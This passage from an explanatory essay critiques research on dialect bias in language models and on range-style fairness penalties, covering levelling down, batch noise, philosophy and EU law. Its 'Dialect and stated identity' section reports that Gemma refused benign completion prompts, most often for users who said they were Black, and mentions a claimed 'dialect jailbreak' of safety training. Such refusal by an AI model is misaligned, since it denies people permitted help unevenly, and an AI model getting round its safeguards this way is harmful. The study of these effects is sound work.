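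Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English. They tested three models on three sets of questions and reported accuracy drops of up to about 20%. That figure exaggerates the problem because it includes only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English. Any rewording changes some answers by chance, and this measure counts right answers that become wrong but not wrong answers that become right.

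Gemma 2B, the smallest model, scored 34.1% in standard English and 34.2% in African American English on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But its accuracy fell by 15.6 points on the questions it had first answered correctly.

The plain comparison is also flawed because it includes only questions that the software could change, which differ between dialects. GPT-4o mini appears to lose 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English, the largest drop of the six varieties. But among questions it had answered correctly in standard English, Chicano English caused the smallest drop. The 6.1 points therefore probably reflect a harder set of questions. Topic creates the same problem for implicit cohorts.

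Pan and colleagues also traced the errors to particular grammatical rules. Three had especially large effects: using "y'all", using "it" where standard English has "there" (as in "it's a man outside"), and dropping "is" or "are" before a noun. Each accounted for at least 45% of the drop in accuracy where it applied. A developer could add training examples with these features without covering every aspect of a dialect.

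Further training can close or even reverse a dialect gap. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three models on text from 18 varieties of English and then on general instructions. They tested the models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and on a version of GLUE in African American English.

| Model | Standard, before | African American, before | Standard, after | African American, after |
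|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 43.7 |

Qwen's score in African American English rose by 9.5 points, ending slightly above its score in standard English. Gemma's gap also narrowed, from 10.0 to 7.1 points, but its scores fell in both dialects, so a narrower gap alone doesn't show that a model improved.

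Most of these tests use artificial dialect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) instead uses 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. It finds that a model that can detect features of the dialect won't necessarily use them in its replies. According to *DialectLLM* (2026), even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify which variety of English a user was writing. But a model may not need to name a dialect to answer a question in it, so this is weaker evidence of poor service than a drop in the accuracy of its answers.

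### Dialect and stated identity

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether models respond differently to users who state their identity than to users who only write in a dialect. They took 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics from Wikipedia, and asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to respond to each in one sentence. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no identity, and the instruction was in African American English, Singapore English or standard English. Each sentence opening was worded the same way in every prompt.

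Qwen never refused, but Gemma often did, and 98% of its refusals were indirect, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma refused indirectly 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, on about 29% of the prompts, and 116 times when the instruction was in African American English.

Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect bypasses the model's safety training. For African American English, however, most of the difference seems to come from leaving out the statement of identity. In the control condition, which used a standard English instruction and no stated identity, Gemma gave 95 indirect refusals, slightly fewer than with African American English. Singapore English did reduce refusals, to 16, but the researchers used only one instruction in each dialect. The result could depend on its wording, especially since many refusals seem to have involved confusion about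 the request.

Responses to the Singapore English instruction were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text than responses to the standard English one, while responses to the African American English instruction were slightly less close. Responses to both dialects were also somewhat more negative about the people described. The researchers regard this as a loss of protection, although a blunter answer can also be more accurate. For example, when asked about a politician convicted of corruption, the models mentioned the conviction or prison sentence if the prompt was in dialect, but were often vague if the user claimed to be Black or Singaporean.

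Other models' answers have also varied with the user's stated identity. Haq and Saldías cite a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered less accurately when a short biography described the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. Grouping users only by how they write could miss such a gap, because the question was the same for everyone.

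## The range penalty and how it changes training

To narrow the gaps they had found, Patel and colleagues retrained their classifiers with a penalty added to the loss. Training then minimises

Σ l(y, f(x)) + λ · max |Sᵢ − Sⱼ|.

In the first term, x is a piece of text, y is its correct label, f(x) is the classifier's output and l(y, f(x)) is the loss on that example. The sum runs over the whole training set. In the second term, Sᵢ is the summed cohort loss, the total loss over all examples in cohort i, and Sⱼ is the same for cohort j. The vertical bars drop the minus sign from a negative difference, and the maximum is over all pairs of cohorts. The developer chooses λ (lambda), the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0 the formula gives ordinary training, and the study also used 0.5 and 0.8.

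The largest difference is always between the cohort with the highest summed loss and the cohort with the lowest, so the second term is λ times the range. Planners use penalties of the same form. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2022) lists the range among eight common measures of inequality that a planner can add to an objective, such as minimising customers' total travel time to the nearest facility. The planner can also optimise the original objective while keeping the inequality below a fixed limit. A limit is easier to interpret than λ because it has the same units as the quantity being compared.

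For simplicity, Patel and colleagues penalised only the difference between the two extreme cohorts. They considered including every pair, but judged that this would take a lot of computation and found it hard to decide how much each difference should count. The extra computation seems minor, since even 20 cohorts have only 190 pairs, and 190 subtractions take almost no time compared with running a neural network on a batch of text.

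Choosing the weights is a more serious difficulty. *GIFAIR-FL* (Yue, Nouiehed and Al Kontar, 2021) trains a model across many phones or other devices without collecting their data, and penalises differences in average loss between groups of devices. It gives every pair of groups the same weight. With four groups, the six differences add up to three times the highest loss plus the second highest, minus the third highest and minus three times the lowest. The groups with the highest and lowest losses still affect the penalty most, but the middle two also contribute.

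Patel and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the classifier after each batch, and noted that the extreme pair can change from one step to the next. They published no code with the formula, but a direct implementation would look like this:

```
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch of examples
    compute the loss on each example
    total = sum of these losses
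    for each cohort c:
        S[c] = sum of the losses on the batch's examples from c
    high = the cohort with the largest S
    low  = the cohort with the smallest S
    objective = total + λ × (S[high] − S[low])
    adjust the classifier slightly to lower the objective
```

Training requires a cohort label for every example, but the trained classifier receives only the text. It can therefore treat cohorts differently only to the extent that they write differently.

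### How much each example counts

Suppose every example belongs to exactly one cohort. The total loss is then the sum of the cohorts' summed losses. If H is the highest of these and L the lowest, the objective is

(1 + λ) · H + (1 − λ) · L + the summed losses of the other cohorts.

The penalty therefore changes how much each example counts in training:

| λ | Weight in the highest-loss cohort | Weight in the lowest-loss cohort | Weight elsewhere |
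|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

At λ = 0.8, an example in the highest-loss cohort counts nine times as much as one in the lowest-loss cohort. A change to the classifier that lowers H by 1 and raises L by 8 lowers the objective by 0.2 but raises the total loss by 7. The classifier can therefore become much worse for the best-served cohort even while that cohort's weight is positive.

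At λ = 1, the lowest-loss cohort's loss has no effect on training, and above 1, training raises it. Suppose λ is 1.5 and some change raises L by 10 without changing any other cohort's loss. The first term rises by 10 and the penalty falls by 15, so the objective falls by 5. This is levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making the better-served cohorts worse off without helping the worst-served.

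Once L reaches the second-lowest summed loss, levelling down can narrow the range further only by raising both cohorts' losses together. Raising each by 10 adds 20 to the first term and narrows the range by 10, so it lowers the objective only if λ is above 2.

### Sums and means

A cohort's summed loss depends on how many examples it has as well as on how well the classifier does on them. Suppose one cohort has 10,000 examples with an average loss of 0.5, and another has 2,000 with an average loss of 0.8. The sums are 5,000 and 1,600, so the larger cohort has the higher summed loss even though the classifier does better on it. At λ = 0.8, the formula as printed gives the larger cohort's examples a weight of 1.8 and the smaller cohort's a weight of 0.2.

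Closing the gap in average loss would increase the penalty. If the smaller cohort's average loss fell to 0.5, its sum would fall to 1,000, and the difference between the sums would grow from 3,400 to 4,000. The sums would be equal only if the smaller cohort's average loss were five times the larger cohort's.

In the Trustpilot data, the printed formula may have given extra weight to a cluster that the classifier already served well. If the two weak clusters together held at most 23% of the test reviews, as the gender figures suggest, the larger of the two strong clusters held at least 38%. The classifier's mistakes in that strong cluster would then amount to at least 4.2% of all test reviews, and its mistakes in either weak cluster to at most 3.7%. This comparison uses the number of mistakes as a rough substitute for the summed loss and assumes that the training reviews were similar.

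The obvious correction is to compare average losses:

M + λ · (h − l),

where M is the average loss over all examples, h is the highest cohort loss and l is the lowest. A cohort with a share p of the examples has an average that divides by p times as many examples as M does. Relative to ordinary training, an example in the worst cohort therefore has a weight of 1 + λ/p, and one in the best cohort has a weight of 1 − λ/p, where p is the share of the cohort in question. The second weight turns negative once λ exceeds the best cohort's share of the data.

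In the example with 12,000 reviews, the better-served cohort has five sixths of the data. At λ = 0.8, its weight is 0.04 and the other cohort's is 5.8, so the worse-served cohort now gets the extra weight. But with four equal cohorts, the threshold is only 0.25, and both of the study's λ values exceed it.

A program could also use a sum in the first term and averages in the penalty. The next table compares the three versions at λ = 0.8 for a batch with 16 examples from each of four cohorts.

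| First term | Penalty compares | Weight in the worst cohort | Weight in the best cohort | λ at which the best cohort's weight reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sums | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average | Averages | 4.2 | −2.2 | 0.25 |
| Sum | Averages | 1.05 | 0.95 | 16 |

Patel and colleagues don't say whether their code used sums, averages or a mix of the two. With sums throughout, λ = 0.8 would be a strong penalty that might have favoured the wrong cohort. With averages throughout, it would probably have caused levelling down, and with a mix it would have had little effect. A developer who wants to reproduce the study therefore can't just copy λ. With cohorts of equal size, for example, 0.8 with sums has the same effect as 0.2 with averages.

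Yue and colleagues use averages and set an upper limit on λ to keep every weight positive. For two groups of one device each, the limit is the smaller group's share of the data, which keeps the weights positive whichever group is better served. For four groups of ten equal devices, the limit is 0.083, a third of the threshold for the range penalty, because the group with the lowest loss appears in three of the six pairs.

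### When making people worse off improves the score

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, provide a general test for penalties of this kind. They score a classifier by its average loss plus λ times a deviation, which measures how much the average loss varies between groups. They propose seven properties that this score should have, borrowing from finance, where analysts summarise the possible losses on an investment in one number. Monotonicity and convexity are the two most useful properties for understanding the range penalty.

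Monotonicity requires that if no group's loss rises, the score doesn't rise either. Making some groups worse off and none better off can then never improve the score. Williamson and Menon take the condition for it from earlier work by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

deviation ≤ worst group's loss − average loss,

where the deviation includes the factor λ, and the condition must hold for every possible set of group losses.

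If we raise every group's loss to that of the worst group, the deviation becomes zero and the score equals the worst group's loss. No group's loss has fallen, so this score must be at least as high as the original one, which was the average loss plus the deviation. Subtracting the original average from both scores gives the condition, so the condition is necessary.

For the range penalty, the deviation is λ · (h − l). The condition is hardest to meet when only one cohort is better off and all the others share the highest loss. If that cohort's share is p, the average loss is p · (h − l) below the worst, so the condition becomes

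λ · (h − l) ≤ p · (h − l),

which means that λ can be at most p. This is the same threshold as before. A developer who doesn't know which cohort will end up best should keep λ below the share of the smallest.

Suppose one of four equally sized cohorts has a loss of 0.4 and the other three have 0.9. The average is 0.775 and the range is 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the score is 1.025. If the first cohort's loss also rose to 0.9, the score would improve to 0.9. At λ = 0.2, the same change would worsen the score from 0.875 to 0.9.

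A score is convex if averaging two sets of losses group by group never produces a score higher than the average of the two original scores. Williamson and Menon argue that without convexity, a developer could lower the score just by dividing people into finer groups. The range penalty is convex for any λ.

Convexity and monotonicity together also make simple classifiers easier to train. In logistic regression, for example, the average loss is a bowl-shaped function of the classifier's adjustable numbers, so training can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point. A score with both properties keeps that bowl shape, but a difference between two losses may not. *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning* (Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan, 2023) illustrates this with x² and 2x² − x, which are both bowls. Subtracting the second from the first gives x − x², which is a dome. The loss of a neural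 network isn't bowl-shaped to begin with, so monotonicity matters more there.

Khalili and colleagues developed a method that makes two groups' losses equal. Their proof that it finds the best such classifier assumes that, under the classifier that minimizes a group's loss, that group's loss is no higher than the other group's. The assumption can fail if one group's examples are harder to classify, for instance because its reviews are short or its star ratings are unreliable. Equalizing the losses would then give the other group a higher loss than it would have under a classifier optimized only for the group with harder examples.

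Williamson and Menon also say that adding a constant to every loss should raise the score by the same amount, because the addition doesn't change the unfairness. The printed formula lacks this property when cohorts differ in size. In the example with 12,000 reviews, adding 0.1 to every loss would increase the difference between the sums from 3,400 to 4,200.

Williamson and Menon also write that a penalty on the standard deviation fails convexity. This seems to be a mistake, because the standard deviation is convex. The penalty does fail monotonicity when λ is too large, which means above 0.58 for four equal groups.

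Some deviations avoid the problem more easily. In *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) describe one that counts only the groups with above-average loss. In its simplest form, it is the average amount by which group losses exceed the overall average, counting groups below it as zero. They multiply this deviation by a number between 0 and 1. Even at 1, no example has a negative weight. If one of four equal-sized groups is above the average, a multiplier of 1 gives its examples a weight of 1.75 and all the others 0.75.

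### Noisy batches

The formula defines the range over the whole training set, but the training loop estimates it from a single batch. Suppose a batch has 16 reviews from each of four cohorts, and the losses on individual reviews have a standard deviation of 0.8. Each cohort's average loss in the batch then has a standard error of 0.2. Even if the four cohorts' true average losses are equal, the range in a batch averages about 0.41. With 1,024 reviews from each cohort, it would average about 0.05.

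Noise also makes the weights wrong. If the worst cohort's true loss is 0.1 higher than the other three cohorts', it has the highest measured loss in only about 39% of these batches. In about 14% it has the lowest, so its examples count for less than usual. Under the printed formula at λ = 0.8, its examples get an average weight of about 1.2 instead of 1.8.

The part of the range that comes from chance is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making losses more similar within each cohort, without narrowing any gap between cohorts.

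Many other fairness penalties have this problem. *fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) points out that the average violation measured in small batches is a biased estimate of the violation over all the data. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves a similar result for its own penalty and notes that the usual convergence guarantee for batch training requires unbiased estimates. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) tested several methods on the Adult income data with batches of two and eight people. Most did worse than with all the data at each step, but the paper's own method, which uses an unbiased estimate, performed consistently.

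Small cohorts may also be missing from a batch. A cohort with 2% of the data has no examples in about 27% of random batches of 64. Its average loss is then undefined, and its summed loss is zero, which the training loop above would treat as the lowest loss of any cohort. The program should skip absent cohorts, but the penalty then does nothing for those cohorts in that batch.

Drawing the same number of examples from every cohort solves this problem and makes sums and averages give the same extreme pair. But it also changes the first term of the formula, because small cohorts then count as much as large ones. Another option is to choose the extreme pair from each cohort's losses over the last 100 batches. With 16 reviews per cohort in each batch, this would reduce the standard error from 0.2 to 0.02, although the older losses come from a slightly different classifier.

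### Extreme pairs that change

Weights can jump between steps even without noise. If two cohorts have losses of 0.500 and 0.501, a tiny change to the classifier reverses their order, and under the printed formula at λ = 0.8 their weights of 0.2 and 1.8 swap. Training may then alternate between helping one cohort and the other. With more than two cohorts, the penalty also gives no extra weight to the second-worst cohort, however close its loss is to the worst.

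Researchers who train for the worst group have found similar problems. An earlier method picked the worst group at each step, whereas *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) changes the groups' weights gradually, which it describes as important for stability. *STaR-DRO* (2026) warns that group weights can still vary so much that training becomes brittle. It therefore multiplies each group's loss by a factor between 1 and a fixed maximum, so no group has less than its ordinary weight.

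A smooth approximation to the maximum also prevents sudden jumps. Buyl and colleagues use the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which for cohort losses would be

log(e^(s·L₁) + e^(s·L₂) + … + e^(s·L_K)) / s,

where L₁ to L_K are the losses of the K cohorts. I have added the number s, which controls how closely the result follows the true maximum. With s = 20 and losses of 0.90, 0.89, 0.85 and 0.80, the cohorts receive 43%, 35%, 16% and 6% of the extra weight. The true maximum would give all of it to the first cohort.

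### Overlapping cohorts

The weights are more complicated when someone belongs to several cohorts, such as women and implicit cohort 2. A person in both the highest-loss and the lowest-loss cohort has weight added for one and subtracted for the other. The table gives an invented example for the version with averages, at λ = 0.2. The example has four implicit cohorts of equal size, each half women and half men.

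| Reviewers | Share of the data | Average loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in cohort 2 | 12.5% | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Men in cohort 2 | 12.5% | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| Other women | 37.5% | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Other men | 37.5% | 0.85 | 1.0 |

Cohort 2 has the highest loss, at 0.90, and women have the lowest, at 0.65. The classifier does worst on the women in cohort 2, but they have less weight than the men in that cohort because women as a whole have a low loss. The men in cohort 2 have nearly twice the weight of the other men, although the classifier does equally badly on both groups.

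Patel and colleagues note that their formula can also be applied to narrow cohorts, such as people of one gender and ethnic background in one country. They say they varied how narrow the cohorts were during training, but they don't say when or how. Treating women in cohort 2 as a separate cohort would solve the problem in the example, but if the data is divided into eight groups, an evenly divided batch of 64 contains only eight reviews from each.

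Summed losses don't work well when the comparison mixes broad and narrow cohorts. The summed loss of women in cohort 2 can never exceed that of all women, so a narrow cohort can't have the highest sum if the comparison includes a broader cohort that contains it.

### Equal loss and equal accuracy

The penalty acts on loss, but the study's aim was equal accuracy. Suppose the classifier rates 80% of the reviews in cohort A correctly, giving the correct rating a probability of 0.6 in those reviews and 0.3 in the rest. In cohort B it rates 70% correctly, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.8 and 0.19. The average loss is about 0.65 in both cohorts, so the penalty is close to zero, but accuracy differs by ten percentage points.

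The penalty can also shrink without any change in accuracy if the classifier becomes less confident about a well-served cohort's reviews but still gives the same answers. This can happen even though the classifier isn't given cohort membership, because implicit cohorts are designed to differ in their language.

Loss is still worth comparing when people use the probabilities themselves. Khalili and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where both the final answer and a well-estimated probability matter. For a star rating or a voice command, the user usually sees only the answer. Williamson and Menon acknowledge in the published version of *Fairness risk measures* that they measured fairness with the training loss, while a developer may often care about the share of wrong answers.

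Developers can't use accuracy directly in the penalty, because a slight adjustment to the classifier usually changes no answers, so training can't determine which adjustments would reduce the penalty. The average probability of the correct answer does change smoothly, and Buyl and colleagues' software can penalise differences in it. They caution that these averages only approximate the results of a classifier that gives definite answers. In the example above, the average is 0.54 for cohort A and 0.62 for cohort B, so this penalty would help cohort A, which already has the higher accuracy.

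Unreliable ratings can also distort the penalty. If a reviewer clicks one star by mistake and the classifier gives that rating a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9, about as much as ten reviews combined at a probability of 0.5. A cohort with many such mistakes may keep the highest loss however well the classifier handles its language. The extra weight then pushes the classifier towards learning the mistakes.

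Finally, the penalty compares losses on the training data, which a large neural network can memorise. If the training losses of the best and worst cohorts fall to 0.01 and 0.02, the range is 0.01 and the penalty has almost no effect, even if accuracy on new reviews still differs by five points. A developer therefore has to choose λ by comparing the cohorts' accuracy on reviews kept out of training.

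## What the range penalty did to parity and accuracy

Patel and colleagues retrained their classifiers with the penalty and measured the standard deviation of test performance between cohorts. It fell on all three datasets, and is apparently in percentage points of accuracy.

| Dataset | No penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | Fall at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 2.96 | 2.80 | 2.62 | 11% |
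| Trustpilot | 1.81 | 1.61 | 1.06 | 41% |
| Yelp | 1.55 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 11% |

The reported drop of 10 to 12% is right for the voice assistant and Yelp but far too low for Trustpilot. Most of the drop on Yelp came by λ = 0.5, while most of the drop on Trustpilot came between 0.5 and 0.8.

The standard deviation fell at every step on all three datasets, which is the best evidence that the penalty had an effect. If the three classifiers for each dataset differed only by chance, all six orders of their standard deviations would be equally likely, and there would be a 1 in 216 chance of this pattern.

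These figures describe groups that Patel and colleagues made by randomly combining explicit and implicit cohorts, such as gender with the first implicit cohort, to check the penalty on a wider range of groups. The table therefore doesn't show how much the penalty narrowed the gaps between the four implicit cohorts alone, or between men and women alone.

Before retraining, the standard deviation across the four implicit cohorts was 1.1 points on Yelp and 2.05 for the voice assistant. Both figures are lower than those for the combined cohorts, as expected, because the combined cohorts are narrower and narrower groups usually differ more. On Trustpilot, the standard deviation across the implicit cohorts was 2.6 points, well above the 1.81 for the combined cohorts. Perhaps the random combinations included little of the two clusters on which the classifier did worst. The largest improvement in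 the study may therefore come from a comparison that left out much of the largest gap.

The penalty was supposed to reduce the range, but the range may not have shrunk everywhere. An 11% fall in the standard deviation does not guarantee a smaller range when there are three or more cohorts, and even a 41% fall does not guarantee one when there are six or more.

### The cost in accuracy

In their conclusion, Patel and colleagues report "minimal impact" on overall performance. In an appendix, they write that as λ increased, parity improved for almost all the cohorts but performance declined for those same cohorts, a pattern they call typical of fairness constraints. Both statements can be true if the declines were small. The study shows the cohorts' results in charts but has no table comparing overall accuracy with and without the penalty.

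Levelling down could lower overall accuracy only very slightly. If two cohorts are the same size and retraining lowers accuracy by one point in the better one only, the standard deviation across cohorts and overall accuracy both fall by half a point. In that case, levelling down could account for the whole improvement on Yelp while lowering overall accuracy by 0.17 points. The corresponding losses would be 0.34 points for the voice assistant and 0.75 for Trustpilot.

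The researchers report one result for each setting, with no repeated runs to show how much the figures vary by chance. They didn't try λ above 0.8, so we don't know where the benefit stops or the damage to accuracy becomes serious. They also didn't test a rival method. Giving extra weight to the worst cohort's examples might have narrowed the gaps as much, or done so with less damage to accuracy.

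The standard deviation alone can't show whether retraining helped. The next table illustrates this with two invented outcomes for two cohorts of equal size.

| | Cohort A | Cohort B | Standard deviation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90% | 80% | 5 points | 85% |
| Helpful outcome | 88% | 84% | 2 points | 86% |
| Harmful outcome | 82% | 78% | 2 points | 80% |

The standard deviation falls by 60% in both the helpful and the harmful outcome. In the helpful outcome, cohort B gains four points and cohort A loses two. In the harmful one, both cohorts lose points, even though the penalty was meant to help cohort B. If the declines in the 2020 appendix extended to the worst cohort, the actual result was a milder version of the harmful outcome.

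### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have long debated this problem as an objection to egalitarianism. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) distinguishes two versions of the objection. The better-known version holds that reducing inequality is not in itself an improvement. The other holds that egalitarians must sometimes recommend reducing inequality even when nobody benefits. Egalitarians usually answer the second version by treating equality as one of several values, which the others can outweigh. The paper argues that this answer is inadequate.

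The 2020 formula has the same structure as the egalitarians' answer, because it adds inequality, multiplied by λ, to the total loss. Whether it can favour pure levelling down depends on λ. If λ is below the threshold in Williamson and Menon's monotonicity condition, a change that hurts some cohorts and helps none never improves the score. A small λ meets the second version of the objection but not the first, because any narrowing of the gap still counts as a benefit, even if other losses outweigh it.

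*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) gives an example in which ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If the medicine were shared equally, everyone would get four units and die, while unequal shares could save eight people. A voice assistant could present a similar problem with lower stakes. If people stop using it when it misunderstands a third of their requests, equalizing performance at that error rate would leave it with no users.

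They also discuss a proposal by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, who criticise fairness research for accepting levelling down by default. The proposal, called "levelling up", would require every group to have at least a minimum selection rate, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) or recall (the true positive rate), instead of requiring equal rates. With a minimum accuracy of 83%, the helpful outcome in the table would pass and the harmful one would fail.

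A minimum would also allow accuracies of 99% and 83%, which some people would still consider unfair. And if it applies to a cohort's average, the cohort may pass even if the classifier falls below the minimum for most of its members. Suppose the minimum is 80%, and the classifier is 79% accurate for 95 people and 100% accurate for the other five. The average is 80.05%, so the cohort passes. Hertweck and colleagues make the same point about benefits in general.

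### Why parity might still matter

Hertweck and colleagues defend comparing groups as a test for bias, not as a description of a just outcome. In their view, a theory of justice specifies what each individual should receive, and comparing groups can reveal whether the mistakes real systems make fall unfairly on some people.

In one example, every student in a class deserves a B, but a biased teacher gives everyone in a small group a C. The grades vary little overall because so few students are affected, but comparing the groups' averages reveals the bias. Another example shows that equal rates don't prove that a system treats people well. A bank clerk decides on loans by tossing a coin, so approval rates are about the same in every group, although the decisions ignore whether anyone can repay.

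This defence is a stronger argument for measuring accuracy by cohort than for adding a penalty. A developer who finds a gap could instead collect more writing from the cohort with the lowest accuracy or correct that cohort's labels. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing equality between groups still risks levelling down, even when the theory of justice behind it isn't egalitarian.

Developers can also combine equality with a minimum for each group, which makes levelling down impossible, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). If the minimum is the accuracy each cohort had before retraining, even the helpful outcome in the table fails the requirement, because cohort A loses two points. Minimums of 85% for cohort A and 80% for cohort B would allow that outcome and rule out the harmful one.

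Other philosophers consider which group has the less accurate predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably compromising its predictions for advantaged groups. Levelling down would not satisfy them, because it improves nothing for the disadvantaged group.

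Their account also raises doubts about some of the gaps in the 2020 study. On both review sites the classifier was less accurate for men, who are not usually considered a disadvantaged group. Nobody knows whether the members of the implicit cohort with the worst results are disadvantaged. A cluster of wealthy people who write sarcastic reviews would have a weaker claim than a cluster of people whose dialect has long counted against them.

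The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses Babic and Johnson King, who argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. The classifier with accuracy parity in the first section's table would fail their test, because it has 12 false positives and 8 false negatives in cohort A but 10 of each in cohort B.

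### Levelling down and EU law

EU law bans both direct and indirect discrimination. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) compares these two kinds with definitions of fairness for algorithms. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic, and the law allows very few justifications for it. Indirect discrimination is when a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with other people. Such a practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim.

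An accuracy gap is more likely to be indirect discrimination. In the 1986 case that introduced the concept, a company offered a pension scheme only to full-time employees. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could discriminate against women if far more women than men worked part-time. A classifier that handles a minority's dialect badly may likewise disadvantage its members without using their ethnicity.

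Because the legal test compares groups, making everyone worse off could remove the disadvantage. For example, the employer could have closed the pension scheme to everyone. A company that retrains its classifier until it is equally inaccurate for all ethnic groups might remove the evidence against it without helping any of its customers.

Levelling down might also create a new legal problem. When λ is large enough to give the best-served cohort a negative weight, the company is deliberately training the classifier to perform worse for that cohort. If the cohort consists of women, they could argue that the company treated them less favourably because of their sex. Good intentions might not be a defence, because direct discrimination in EU law doesn't require a discriminatory motive.

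For goods and services, the EU directives protect only sex and racial or ethnic origin. Customers who share only a writing style would have no claim under those rules, however large the performance gap. Weerts and colleagues add that the Court has not explicitly recognised discrimination based on a combination of characteristics, which makes narrow groups such as older women from one ethnic minority harder to protect.

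### A squared penalty for toxic-language detection

Later researchers have tested similar penalties more thoroughly. In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025), the penalty is called group accuracy parity (GAP). For two groups, it is

(L₁ − L₀)²,

where L₁ and L₀ are the groups' average losses. The averages give extra weight to whichever label is rarer, toxic or safe, so that the common label doesn't dominate.

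The 2020 penalty pushes the groups with the highest and lowest losses together with the same force whether their losses differ by 0.2 or 0.02. A squared penalty pushes in proportion to the difference, so its force is ten times weaker at 0.02 than at 0.2. Squaring avoids sudden jumps in the weights when the two groups swap ranks, but the push becomes very weak before the gap closes.

Gupta and colleagues compared GAP with two other methods. CLA, by Shen and colleagues, adds

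λ · Σ |L(y, g) − L(y)|

to the ordinary loss. L(y, g) is the average loss on examples with label y in group g, L(y) is the average for that label in all groups, and the sum covers every combination of label and group. CLA aims for equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates, and no group drops out of the penalty just because it isn't at an extreme. The other method, ADV, uses an adversary, a part of the system that works against the classifier during training. It aims for equal false positive rates.

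The researchers used two datasets: 24,783 tweets, which a program had sorted into African American English and standard American English, and 89,517 online comments about women or men. They trained only the final classification layer of a BERT model and repeated the training from five random starts. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Under ordinary training, the better-served groups were tweets in standard English and comments about women.

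| Dataset | Training | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Gap (points) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Ordinary | 90.35 | 84.47 | 5.88 | 88.84 |
| Tweets | GAP | 87.35 | 87.26 | 0.09 | 87.32 |
| Tweets | CLA | 87.82 | 86.87 | 0.95 | 87.57 |
| Tweets | ADV | 86.88 | 84.52 | 2.36 | 86.27 |
| Comments | Ordinary | 86.41 | 82.49 | 3.9 | 84.68 |
| Comments | GAP | 84.51 | 84.23 | 0.28 | 84.38 |
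| Comments | CLA | 85.23 | 83.41 | 1.82 | 84.43 |
| Comments | ADV | 84.17 | 82.91 | 1.26 | 83.61 |

GAP almost eliminated the accuracy gap on both datasets. On the tweets, accuracy rose by 2.8 points for African American English and fell by 3.0 points for standard English, so about half the narrowing came from worse results for the better-served group. ADV narrowed the gap on the tweets almost entirely by lowering accuracy for standard English, which fell by 3.5 points, while accuracy for African American English rose by only 0.05 points.

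The comparison favoured GAP, because the researchers judged all three methods by the accuracy gap and only GAP was designed to reduce it. They also say GAP corresponds one to one with the accuracy gap. This can't be true in general, because two groups can have the same average loss but different accuracies, as the previous section showed. Here, though, equalising the losses did bring the accuracies very close together.

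The gain for African American English may not have benefited the people who wrote the tweets. Annotators had labelled about 97% of these tweets toxic, compared with 75% of those in standard English. A classifier that called every tweet in African American English toxic would therefore be about 97% accurate for that group, far better than any classifier in the table. The simplest way to raise accuracy for the group is to flag more of its tweets as toxic.

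Earlier studies found that annotators were biased against features of African American English. If the labels here reflect that bias, a more accurate classifier would partly be reproducing it, and could remove more harmless tweets by people who write in the dialect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this risk but leave it to future work. Star ratings shouldn't have this problem, because the writer normally supplies the label.

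In the repeated runs on the tweets, the accuracy gap under ordinary training typically varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points between random starts, depending on the type of network. With two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap, so the standard deviation varied by 0.05 to 0.15 points. The drop of 0.17 on Yelp in the 2020 results is only slightly larger than the top of that range. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and training an entire network could produce more variation than training one layer.

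### Choosing how much fairness to buy

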